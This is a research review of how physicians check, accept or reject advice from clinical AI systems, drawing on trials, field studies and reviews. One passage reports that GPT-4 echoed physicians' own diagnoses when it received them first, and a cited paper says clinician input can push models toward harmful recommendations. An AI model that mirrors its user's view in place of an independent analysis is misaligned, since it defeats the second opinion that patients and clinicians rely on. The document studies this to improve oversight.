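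### Where explanations have helped

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations improved accuracy, but all the advice in its experiment was correct. The explanations could therefore have improved accuracy just by persuading people to agree with the system, without helping them judge its advice.

*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* is more encouraging because it included wrong advice. The tool uses a photograph of a person's face to suggest which genetic syndrome they may have. When it was wrong, participants' confidence fell by an average of 0.154 with an explanation and 0.056 with only the prediction. When it was right, their confidence rose by an average of 0.409 with an explanation and 0.296 without one. Useful explanations would produce this pattern, but the differences were too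 uncertain for the researchers to draw a firm conclusion.

Stronger evidence comes from five experiments, reported by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues in 2023, in which 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The AI suggested an exit and sometimes showed the path to it. On difficult mazes, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw only the suggested exit. Those who saw the path could follow it and notice where it ran through a wall, which took much less effort than solving the maze.

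### Making advice cheaper to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people decide whether an explanation is worth the effort of using it. People may accept wrong advice because checking it takes more work than they think it is worth, not because they trust the AI blindly. When people solved mazes with suggestions from an AI, they relied less on wrong suggestions if the explanation was easier to use or if a correct answer earned them more money. Explanations made little difference on easy mazes, which people could solve without them.

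In simple terms, a check is worth making if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that the check would reveal this, L is the harm from following wrong advice, and c is the cost of the check. A good explanation lowers c or raises d. If a hospital replaces a system that is wrong 12% of the time with one that is wrong 3% of the time, the same check becomes only a quarter as valuable. A busy physician may then reasonably check less, unless the possible harm is very large.

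Fok and Weld argue more generally that an explanation helps people make better decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Describing how the AI reached its answer is not enough. They also think that in most tasks the answer is difficult to verify, whatever the explanation. A person can check the solution to a maze by following a line drawn through it, but no line drawn on an X-ray proves that a shadow is pneumonia. A physician has to read the X-ray herself to verify that, which is the work the system was supposed to help with.

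This explains much of the evidence. The neurosurgeons could not verify a tumour's grade from a heat map, and a fluent paragraph about a skin condition gave lay people nothing they could check. But an explanation that cannot confirm advice can sometimes still show that the advice is wrong. For example, a physician who sees that an alert relied on a wrongly recorded breathing rate can reject it without knowing the patient's true risk. An accurate breathing rate, however, would not prove that the patient is deteriorating. Explanations in medicine may therefore be more useful for catching bad inputs than for confirming good advice.

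The bone density example shows the limits of this. The highlighted area was evidence that the model was using the wrong information, and a clinician could have seen it without further tests. But it would have helped her only if she had recognised what it meant and distrusted the prediction as a result.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos argued in 2021 that people rarely think carefully about each recommendation and its explanation. They develop a general sense of whether to trust the AI and rely on that sense instead, and an explanation may just make the AI seem more competent. If that is right, clearer explanations will not be enough, and designers also need to keep people from accepting recommendations too quickly.

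In one experiment, 199 people had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. One design made people choose an ingredient before they saw the AI's recommendation. Another made them wait for the recommendation, and a third showed it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than showing explanations did. However, people tended to dislike the designs that worked best. People who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more than others, so such a design might help least where staff are inclined to accept whatever the screen shows.

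In the apartment price experiments, too, seeing a model's formula was no longer a disadvantage when people wrote down their own estimates first. An initial answer gives people something to compare the advice with, and a reason to look more closely if the two differ. The neurosurgeons asked to see the explanation more often when they disagreed with the AI.

But the neurosurgeons always answered first, and they still gave up eight correct answers when the AI contradicted them. In 39 of the 89 decisions where the AI was wrong, the surgeon had already made the same mistake, so there was no disagreement to prompt a second look.

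Asking people to reflect on the AI doesn't necessarily help, either. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* describes a procedure meant to help physicians adjust their trust in the AI while they considered a list of possible diagnoses. Physicians who followed it were no more accurate than those who didn't, and they overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%. Nothing in the procedure warned them when they were trusting the AI too much.

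### How much the user knows

Some evidence supports the worry that inexperienced users may not notice a bad explanation. False reasons misled medical students and lay people more than they misled primary care physicians. The insulin study also fits this pattern, since scrambled explanations hurt less experienced clinicians most.

But the same clinicians gained most from good explanations. A senior physician who would have chosen nearly the right dose anyway has little to gain. An explanation may therefore help most when the user knows enough to notice if it is wrong but not enough to reach the answer easily alone. A trainee who makes better decisions with explanations when the system is right may still not notice when an explanation is wrong, so supervisors would also need to see how she responds to wrong explanations.

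The evidence for this idea is thin. The insulin study had only four clinicians in each group, and the "senior" ones had four to six years' experience. The experiment on skin conditions compared physicians with lay people, who differ in more than medical knowledge. Experienced specialists may also be overconfident and ignore good explanations, and none of these comparisons would have shown that clearly.

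### What recent reviews conclude

Reviews of the research are more favourable to explanations than most of the individual experiments described here. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 53 of which dealt with explanations or ways of communicating uncertainty. Of those 53, 38 reported benefits, such as better understanding or diagnostic accuracy. Twenty-two, including some of the same studies, found that the format matters, because some explanations demanded more mental effort or made people rely too heavily on the system.

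These counts don't show how large the benefits were, or how often explanations helped anyone reject wrong advice. Strong and colleagues caution against treating their counts as an estimate of how well people and AI work together, because the studies measured very different things. Few of the studies tracked patient outcomes.

Experts can rate one kind of explanation more highly than another without making different decisions. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 22 general practitioners explanations in four formats for difficult lung cases. The physicians trusted highlighted text most, but the format had no significant effect on their accuracy. They were right in more than 95% of cases even with the less reliable version of the system, so there was little room for improvement. Every version came with an explanation, so the study also cannot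 show whether having one helped.

In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) found 51 medical imaging studies in which clinicians had evaluated explanations. They excluded another 90 articles because no health professional had taken part in the evaluation. Feature attributions such as heat maps often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effects on decisions were less clear. Explanations that showed similar cases or used medical concepts, such as the shape of a lesion, looked more promising in several studies.

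That difference makes sense if explanations help by giving experts something to check, since a radiologist can compare a scan with a similar case or look for a named feature herself. But Ud Din and colleagues call the research "methodologically fragile". They rated only eight of the 51 studies as having a low risk of bias, partly because they automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk. The apparent advantage of similar cases and medical concepts could also come from differences in the tasks or participants.

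Small studies have particular trouble measuring how experts respond to wrong advice, because accurate systems give so little of it. Suppose an explanation raised the share of wrong advice that experts rejected from 50% to 60%. A trial comparing two separate groups would need nearly 400 decisions about wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this. If the system were wrong 12% of the time, each group would have to make more than 3,200 decisions in total, or about 130 neurosurgeons reading 25 scans each. The trial would need even more surgeons if some consistently trusted the system more than others did. Researchers can use fewer participants if they plant more errors, but the participants may then become more suspicious than they would be at work.

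## Do experts catch errors when they review the output?

Case review works only if the expert notices when an output is wrong. A hospital relies on this when it installs an imperfect system because a physician will check its advice, and so does a regulator that requires human oversight. Researchers can test the assumption by giving experts output with known errors and counting how many they find.

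### Planted errors in a chatbot's advice

The journal *NEJM AI* published one such trial in April 2026. Its 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a chatbot's answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, according to the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They could use ordinary medical references and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

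*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) reports that the physicians reached the right diagnosis 90% of the time when the AI's recommendations were unchanged and 76% of the time when some contained errors. Only half of the second group's cases contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, the difference on the altered cases was about 28 percentage points.

On the three altered cases, one group could get good advice and the other could get only bad advice, so some of that difference may be due to good advice helping the first group rather than bad advice misleading the second. No group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show how many physicians would have got those cases wrong on their own. Everyone had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial also can't show whether the training helped, only that it did not solve the problem.

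A study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026 measured detection more directly. Junior clinicians in simulated encounters read medical information from GPT-4o that contained fabricated statements. The clinicians found 15.8% of the fabrications, according to Ashoo, and 13% of the clinicians found none. The clinicians did no better when more was at stake for the patient. Ashoo cautions that experienced physicians might find more.

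GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may fabricate less. But fewer fabrications would not make clinicians better at finding the errors that remain, which may be harder to spot.

Errors are also less frequent in ordinary use than in the trial with 44 physicians. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) cites an evaluation in which Asgari and colleagues classed 1.47% of 12,999 sentences from clinical notes written by language models as fabricated. Of these, 44% could have affected the patient's diagnosis or treatment. At that rate, a physician would read about 150 sentences for every serious fabrication and might stop reading closely long before reaching one. The models also left out relevant information at a rate of 3.45%. Omissions may be harder to catch than fabrications because nothing on the page looks wrong.

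### What checking a written answer involves

A chatbot's answer often comes with references, which seem to make it easy to check. Ashoo divides the work into three steps:

1. Do the references exist, and do they contain the information that the answer attributes to them?
2. Has the model interpreted them correctly, including their limitations and the patients they left out?
3. Does the conclusion follow from all the evidence together, and does it suit this patient?

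Suppose a physician asks a chatbot about an elderly patient with severe kidney disease who is at risk of a stroke. The chatbot recommends a low dose of a drug and cites two trials. She spends a minute or two opening both and finds that they exist. One reports that the drug prevented strokes, and the other that a low dose was safe for people with severe kidney disease.

For the second step, she has to read further to learn that the first trial used the full dose and excluded people with severe kidney disease, while the second lasted only a few weeks and did not count strokes. Even if the chatbot reported all of this accurately, its conclusion would be unsupported, because neither trial shows that the low dose prevents strokes in patients like hers. To notice this in the third step, she has to put the argument together herself. She also has to consider information the chatbot doesn't have,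 such as that the patient often forgets to take his pills.

Ashoo thinks the first step is straightforward and the second is slow, and he doubts that physicians have time for the third. He also questions how much work the AI saves them if they do all three properly.

The danger is that a physician stops after the first or second step. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* reports what happened when physicians rated whether each source cited with a model's answer supported that answer. The model raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% overall. The effect of the sources was more mixed:

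| | No source rated as supporting the answer | At least one source rated as supporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician was wrong, then adopted the model's right answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician was right, then resisted the model's wrong answer | 92% | 35% |

Physicians were far more willing to accept an answer when a source seemed to support it, whether the answer was right or wrong. But the researchers did not randomly assign supporting sources to answers, so some physicians may have rated a source as supportive because the answer had already convinced them.

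### Dermatologists who kept their first answer

Reviewers can also err by rejecting good advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports a web experiment in which 223 dermatologists judged whether the skin lesions in 24 pictures were benign or malignant. They marked their answer on a scale from 0 to 100, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. The researchers told them the AI was about 80% accurate, and made it wrong on five of the 24.

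| Dermatologist's first answer | AI's answer | Number of decisions | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2,853 | 2,847 (99.8%) |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 487 (86%) |
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 (10%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 546 | 3 (0.5%) |

The dermatologists in the second row were reluctant to change their minds, whether the AI was right or wrong. They kept 86% of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them, but they also kept nine out of ten wrong answers when the AI was right. Their accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, to 65%. If they had always copied the AI, they would have been right 79% of the time.

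The last row, where the dermatologist and the AI were both wrong, matters most for safety. Dermatologists corrected the mistake in three of 546 cases. As with the neurosurgeons who read brain scans, there was no disagreement to prompt a second look.

The dermatologists were unpaid, saw only a picture and knew that their mistakes would not harm a patient. Küper and colleagues also counted answers between 41 and 60 on the scale as wrong, so a dermatologist who was correct at first and then became unsure could be marked wrong.

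### Errors corrected and errors introduced

Clinicians who read images of the ear were much more willing to follow an AI. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), 13 ear, nose and throat specialists and trainees at a South Korean hospital diagnosed 100 images. Three months later, they diagnosed the same images again, this time seeing the AI's diagnosis but no explanation or confidence score. The AI's main diagnosis was correct for 95 of the 100 images.

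| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 3 professors | 78.7% | 89.7% |
| 5 senior residents | 65.0% | 93.8% |
| 5 junior residents | 54.4% | 86.6% |

Across 1,300 readings, the clinicians corrected 384 of their earlier errors and introduced 46 new ones. In 33 of those 46, the AI had agreed with the clinician's correct first diagnosis, so it is unlikely to have caused the error. Yi and colleagues think these clinicians read the image differently three months later. The AI may have caused the other 13 errors. But if clinicians read images differently after three months, some of the 384 corrections probably weren't due to the AI either.

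The totals are weak evidence of how well the clinicians reviewed the AI's mistakes, because it made so few. It got five images wrong, and 13 clinicians read each of them, for a total of 65 readings. The published counts imply that, after seeing the AI's diagnosis, the clinicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 13 of these readings and from wrong to right in five. The share they got right fell from about two-thirds to just over half.

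Encouraging the clinicians to overrule the AI more often might not have helped. They rejected its diagnosis 104 times and were right in 33 of those cases. The junior residents were right in eight of their 48 rejections. The AI was much more accurate than the clinicians, so when they disagreed with it, they were usually wrong.

The clinicians spent a median of three seconds on each image, with or without the AI, so the study tested quick judgements more than careful review. Yi and colleagues also used only images on which two specialists had independently agreed, which probably made the test easier than normal work by removing many of the hardest ones.

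### Why two checks may catch less than expected

People often assume that a second check makes decisions much safer. Suppose a system that checks scans for tumours is wrong in 10% of cases, and a physician who reads the same scans is wrong in 20%. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in 2% of cases (20% of 10%), so the hospital might expect her review to catch four out of five of the system's errors.

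But some scans are hard for everyone. A faint tumour behind a rib may escape both the system and the physician. Suppose she is wrong in 60% of the cases that the system gets wrong, although her overall error rate is still 20%. For 1,000 scans:

| | Unrelated errors | Errors on the same cases |
|---|---|---|
| System is wrong | 100 | 100 |
| Physician is wrong | 200 | 200 |
| Both are wrong | 20 | 60 |
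| System's errors that the physician can catch | 80 | 40 |

The system and the physician are exactly as accurate in both columns, but three times as many errors get past both of them in the second. The general formula is:

share of cases in which both are wrong = p × q + r × √[p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)]

Here p is the system's error rate, q is the reviewer's, and r is the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors are unrelated. With p = 0.10 and q = 0.20, the first part is 0.02 and the square root is 0.12. A correlation of one-third therefore adds 0.04, for a total of 0.06, which gives the 60 scans in the table. A hospital can't calculate the correlation from the two error rates alone, so it has to test the physicians on cases that the system got wrong.

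The calculation also assumes that the system doesn't influence how the physician reads the scan. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tried to measure shared errors and influence separately. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose illnesses were hard to diagnose. An AI system proposed diagnoses during every consultation, but the physicians saw them in only some consultations, chosen at random.

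When the AI's leading diagnosis was wrong, physicians gave the same diagnosis in 55.8% of cases if they could see it and in 38.8% if they couldn't. The difference could be due to chance, so the evidence that the AI misled anyone is weak. But the 38.8% figure suggests that physicians and AI systems often make the same mistake on hard cases even when neither influences the other. The AI was still useful overall, since the right diagnosis was among the physician's top three in 74.6% of consultations with its help, compared with 62.3% without it.

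A reviewer is most useful when she has information that the system lacks, such as what she learned by examining the patient. A radiologist who has only the scan that the system read is more likely to share its mistakes.

### Accuracy ratings from other models

Another way to help a reviewer is to tell her which outputs need the most attention. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial designed to test this idea with 72 physicians trained in AI. The physicians assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average of judgements by three other models from different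 families.

Knowing ChatGPT's average accuracy gives a physician a reason to be careful, but it does not show her where to look. A rating for each case can do this. However, it helps only if the other models recognise the error. Suppose ChatGPT is wrong in 100 cases and physicians normally miss 60 of these errors. With ratings, they look harder at cases with a red light and miss only 30% of the errors there, but they accept everything with a green light. With these invented numbers, the result depends on how many of the errors get a red light:

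| Errors with a red light | Errors with a green light | Missed under red | Missed under green | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 24 | 20 | 44 |
| 40 | 60 | 12 | 60 | 72 |

In the second row, physicians miss more errors than they would without any ratings, because the green lights have stopped them from checking.

Such ratings probably work better on planted errors than on natural ones. When a researcher inserts a mistake into ChatGPT's answer, other models are unlikely to make the same one. They may be more likely to share a mistake that ChatGPT makes by itself, since developers train many models on similar text. Using models from different families should reduce this problem, but a hospital would still need to test the ratings on naturally occurring errors.

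### Who should give an opinion first

In some experiments with members of the public, people relied less on wrong AI advice when they were asked for their own answer before seeing the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested both orders with 70 American physicians and a specially instructed version of GPT-4. In one group, the AI analysed each written case first. In the other, the physician gave her diagnoses first and then showed them to the AI. In both groups, the AI then produced a table showing where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, with criticism of each diagnosis.

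The physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They scored 75% with only conventional resources. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. So the trial doesn't support the idea that a physician should always go first. However, it doesn't show how either order affects the detection of errors, because the researchers planted none and the AI alone scored at least as well as the physicians who used it. When a system is that accurate, the advice that influences physicians early is usually good.

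The order also changed what the AI wrote. It was supposed to analyse each case independently, but when the physician went first, it had already received her answers. In the 58 cases the researchers compared afterwards, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when she went first, and only 3% of the time when the AI went first. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) raises the same concern, that a clinician's views can push a model towards harmful as well as good advice.

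This undermines the purpose of a second opinion, because the AI may only repeat the physician's view, much as a model can repeat a mistaken diagnosis from an old note. A better design would have the AI finish its analysis before it receives her diagnoses, and hide that analysis until she has recorded them. Each could then reach a different conclusion without having been influenced by the other.

### Physicians who approve notes prepared by an AI

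Google has tested an AI system called g-AMIE that prepares cases for a physician to review (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*). It asks patients about their symptoms in a text chat but is not allowed to give them individual medical advice. It then writes a medical note with possible diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician reads the note and message beside a transcript of the chat, and can edit both before either approving the message or asking for a follow-up consultation.

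The researchers tested this in 60 simulated cases with actors as patients. They compared g-AMIE with two groups who prepared cases under the same restrictions: early-career physicians, and a mixed group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Twenty experienced physicians reviewed the results without knowing who had prepared them. The researchers told the reviewers to act as if they were responsible for what happened to the patient.

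The reviewers approved g-AMIE's message in 56 of the 60 cases, sometimes after editing it. Reviewing took about 40% less time than physicians had spent on a full consultation by text in earlier research. Independent physicians rated g-AMIE's diagnoses and plans more highly than those of either comparison group.

According to the independent ratings, the reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's list of diagnoses in four of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. Edits improved the early-career physicians' lists in 12 cases. The independent physicians also judged that the reviewers often failed to edit the notes appropriately.

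One reason may be that g-AMIE left less to improve, so a change was more likely to do harm, as when the residents overruled the ear system. Vedadi and colleagues also suspect that the ratings may not measure AI-written notes well. Many edits only shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for example by removing the reasons for a diagnosis, and a rater might mark a note down for that.

The reviewers did better with fabricated details. The researchers found these in about one in eight of g-AMIE's notes, roughly as often as the human groups misremembered something, and they report that reviewers consistently corrected them. In one note, g-AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A reviewer can find such an error by comparing the note with the transcript, which is much easier than judging whether a diagnosis is right. This may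 explain why these physicians seem to have done so much better than the junior clinicians who found 15.8% of fabrications. However, the researchers concluded that reviewers consistently corrected fabrications from a qualitative look at the edits, not from a count of planted errors.

The study has other limits, and Stutz and Harris (2025), writing for Google, describe several of them in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*. Actors cannot fully replace patients, and the 60 cases do not represent ordinary practice. The comparison groups had no training in this unusual way of working, which probably made them look worse than they are. In interviews, the reviewers said that the work was mentally demanding and that they wanted more ways to contact the patient directly. Physicians who can question the patient themselves can get information that the AI did not control, but this design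 mostly prevented them from doing so.

### Loss of skill

Reviewers also need to be able to do the task themselves, and they may lose some of that ability if they use the system every day. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a physician uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark suspected growths on the screen.

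In the three months before the AI software arrived, physicians found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without the software. They therefore found adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000 examined. The physicians were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, replied that the software may not be to blame. The number of colonoscopies at the centres nearly doubled after they began using it, so the physicians may have found fewer adenomas because they were tired or rushed. The study compared two periods instead of randomly assigning physicians to use the software or not, so it cannot rule this out. The patients in the two periods may also have differed in ways the researchers did not record.

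Even if the software was responsible, three months seems a short time for an experienced physician to lose a skill. She may instead have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen and searched less actively when there was none. That habit might disappear after a few weeks without the software, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. Budzyń and colleagues' results do not show which of these happened.

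A hospital might accept some loss of unaided skill if its physicians find more adenomas with the software than they did before they had it. But the software will miss some growths, and the physician has to find those unmarked. If she has become worse at this, her review protects patients least when they need it most. The pilots of Air France flight 447 had a similar problem when they suddenly had to fly manually.

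Trainees may never develop the skill. Yi and colleagues raise this concern about ear diagnosis, although their study could not measure it. Their junior residents were almost as accurate as the professors when they used the AI, but were right only about half the time without it. A hospital that looked only at the first figure might think they were ready to review the system's work. Hospitals could check for both problems by having physicians and trainees regularly diagnose some cases without the system and tracking their accuracy. This would also give them practice, but if the cases involved real patients, someone would have to review them afterwards so that no patient lost the benefit of the system.

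## What happens in hospitals, control rooms and public agencies

People in an experiment have a fixed set of cases and a reason to attend to each one. At work, a radiologist has a queue of patients and a police officer may have other calls waiting. Field studies can show whether experts keep questioning and checking a system under these conditions.

### Radiologists in three departments

For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina watched 40 radiologists work at a large American teaching hospital. They observed for more than 500 hours over ten months from January 2019 and recorded over 1,000 cases. Three departments each used a different AI tool. All three tools were neural networks with good published results, and none explained its output. The radiologists formed their own opinion before they looked at the tool's output.

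| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age in children |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the radiologist works from | A CT scan with many thin slices, and older scans | Mammograms, older images, sometimes ultrasound | One X-ray of the hand, and a textbook |
| What the tool shows | A circle around each suspected nodule | A shape over each suspected cancer | An age in years and months |
| What usually happened after a disagreement | The radiologist examined the spot and often changed her report | She glanced at the spot and dismissed the mark | She looked at the same X-ray again and kept her answer |

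In every department, the tool disagreed with the radiologist in most of the cases the researchers observed.

The lung radiologists took these disagreements seriously. They zoomed in on the circled spot, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and compared older scans. The tool circled three spots that one radiologist had not marked. After examining them, he added two to his report and rejected the third. Another recognised two circled spots as bits of bone that can look like nodules. When the tool stopped working one afternoon, a radiologist put her case aside and phoned a technician to try to get the result.

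Lebovitz and colleagues call this interrogating the AI, but the lung radiologists got their answers by examining the CT scan. A circle is fairly easy to check because it marks one place, and the scan shows many views of that place. Even without an explanation from the tool, the radiologists could tell many good suggestions from bad ones to their own satisfaction.

Each breast radiologist evaluated more than 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes on a case. The radiologists' tool marked places on an image, but it marked a lot of harmless tissue, and after years of this the department expected little from it. The radiologists also found it harder to decide whether an abnormality was malignant than to spot it, and the tool's marks didn't help them decide.

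The radiologists also gave no weight to the tool leaving an area unmarked. One said she could not cancel a biopsy of a worrying area just because the tool had not marked it. In another case, a woman came back for more images of an area the tool had not marked, and a second radiologist judged it benign. Following the tool might have spared her the visit, but no one knew how her health would develop, so the case doesn't prove the tool was right.

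The bone age radiologists had welcomed their tool. In published tests, it agreed with specialists in more than 95% of cases on whether a child's bones were normal. But these results were not enough for them. The tool reported ages such as 11 years and 8 months, while the textbook shows one standard X-ray for each year, and the radiologists could not connect the extra months with anything they knew. A leader of AI research at the hospital, by contrast, believed that users need no explanation if they can see that a tool performs well.

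The radiologists wondered whether the tool relied on the wrist bones, which some of them trust less than the finger bones. A heat map highlighting the important parts of the X-ray might have helped. Software that could produce one for this tool was available, but the hospital had not installed it.

The departments differed in workload, images and type of decision, so the study cannot show which difference mattered most. Lebovitz and colleagues also had no data on long-term patient outcomes, so the breast radiologists may have been right to dismiss most of the marks.

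### Sepsis alerts that clinicians confirm or dismiss

The radiologists could ignore a mark without recording why. TREWS, a sepsis warning system developed at Johns Hopkins University, has clinicians open an alert, review the patient's findings and record whether they think the patient has sepsis. Adams, Henry and colleagues studied it at five hospitals in a 2022 *Nature Medicine* paper. Henry and colleagues reported in a companion paper that clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated, so they were not simply ignoring the alerts or agreeing with all of them.

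Among patients with sepsis whom TREWS flagged before they received antibiotics, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower for those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours, after adjusting for how ill the patients were. This is more encouraging than the poor detection rates of the first Epic sepsis model, but it does not show that the alerts saved these patients, because response times were not randomized. A ward with enough staff may both answer alerts sooner and treat patients better. Suchi Saria, who led the research, also founded a company that sells related software.

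Interviews with clinicians who used TREWS suggest that they kept responding to its alerts because they had come to trust it through experience and colleagues' endorsements, and because they valued being free to disagree with it. They did not need a deep understanding of machine learning. They could also judge an alert by examining the patient, which a radiologist with only a single X-ray cannot do.

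### Kenyan clinics where the AI checks the clinician

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, reverses the usual order. The clinician makes a decision and the AI looks for mistakes in it. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's supervised internship and has to deal with almost any illness. The tool, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to a large language model (GPT-4o) each time she finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis. It then shows one of three colours:

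- Green means no concerns.
- Yellow means a moderate concern, which she can open or ignore.
- Red means a serious concern. She has to read and acknowledge it before she continues, but she does not have to change anything.

The model outputs a colour with a reason and a suggested action. For example, a red alert might flag an antibiotic that the patient doesn't need.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that much depended on timing. Penda first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward. An early version also raised so many red alerts about incomplete patient histories that Penda had to relax the threshold. After the launch, staff observing clinicians at work found that responses arrived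 too late because so many clinicians were using the tool at once. Engineers then cut the average wait to less than three seconds.

Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinicians. It ran silently for the others, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so clinicians who saw the alerts were doing little more about them than those who didn't.

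Penda found most of the alerts sound and decided the clinicians needed encouragement. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained how they used the tool, and managers coached individuals. Clinicians also learned how their share of unresolved red alerts compared with their peers'. The overall share of red alerts left unresolved fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the group without it.

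Independent physicians then rated records from a sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. After the coaching began, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors had been only 4%, which could easily have been due to chance. Penda was also still improving the software that month, so the coaching may not explain all of the later improvement.

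The physicians rated written records, so some of the gain may come from better notes. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, and its employees helped write it. Among patients who answered a follow-up call eight days after their visit, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were no better. The difference was not statistically significant.

Korom and colleagues also compared the last colour in each category with the physicians' ratings:

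| Final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

The colours were informative, but physicians still found errors in one in five diagnoses marked with a green tick and one in three green treatment plans. These figures are rough, because two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed. A clinician who accepted a green result without further thought would still be taking a considerable risk.

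### The trial that followed

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics that tested whether fewer recorded errors meant better results for patients. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the AI tool between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or being harmed by a missed diagnosis.

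Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for differences among clinicians and clinics, the estimate slightly favoured the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures. It probably rules out a benefit that large, but a smaller one remains possible.

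A panel of Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts:

| | Alerts |
|---|---|
| **The advice** | |
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 |
| **The clinician's response** | |
| Followed it fully | 195 |
| Followed it partly | 573 |
| Did not follow it | 232 |

The panel judged the clinician's response justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases. Good advice was therefore often not enough to get a good decision, even when it came with reasons and the clinician had to acknowledge it on screen. However, the panel presumably had only the records, and a clinician may have had reasons she didn't write down, such as a patient refusing a test or being unable to pay for it.

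Penda added no incentives to use the tool in this trial, so it is a better guide to ordinary conditions than the earlier study. The earlier study suggests that coaching makes clinicians act on more alerts. But it relied on the share of red alerts left unresolved, which counts every refusal as a failure. If about four alerts in 100 are bad, a clinician who wants a good ranking has a reason to follow those too. Penda could avoid this by having physicians review a sample of refusals and crediting clinicians for the justified ones.

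The news site iAfrica reports that two patients died during the earlier study and that following the AI's alerts might have prevented their deaths. Penda's safety reviews also considered alerts that clinicians in the comparison group never saw, so the report does not show that anyone dismissed a warning about these patients.

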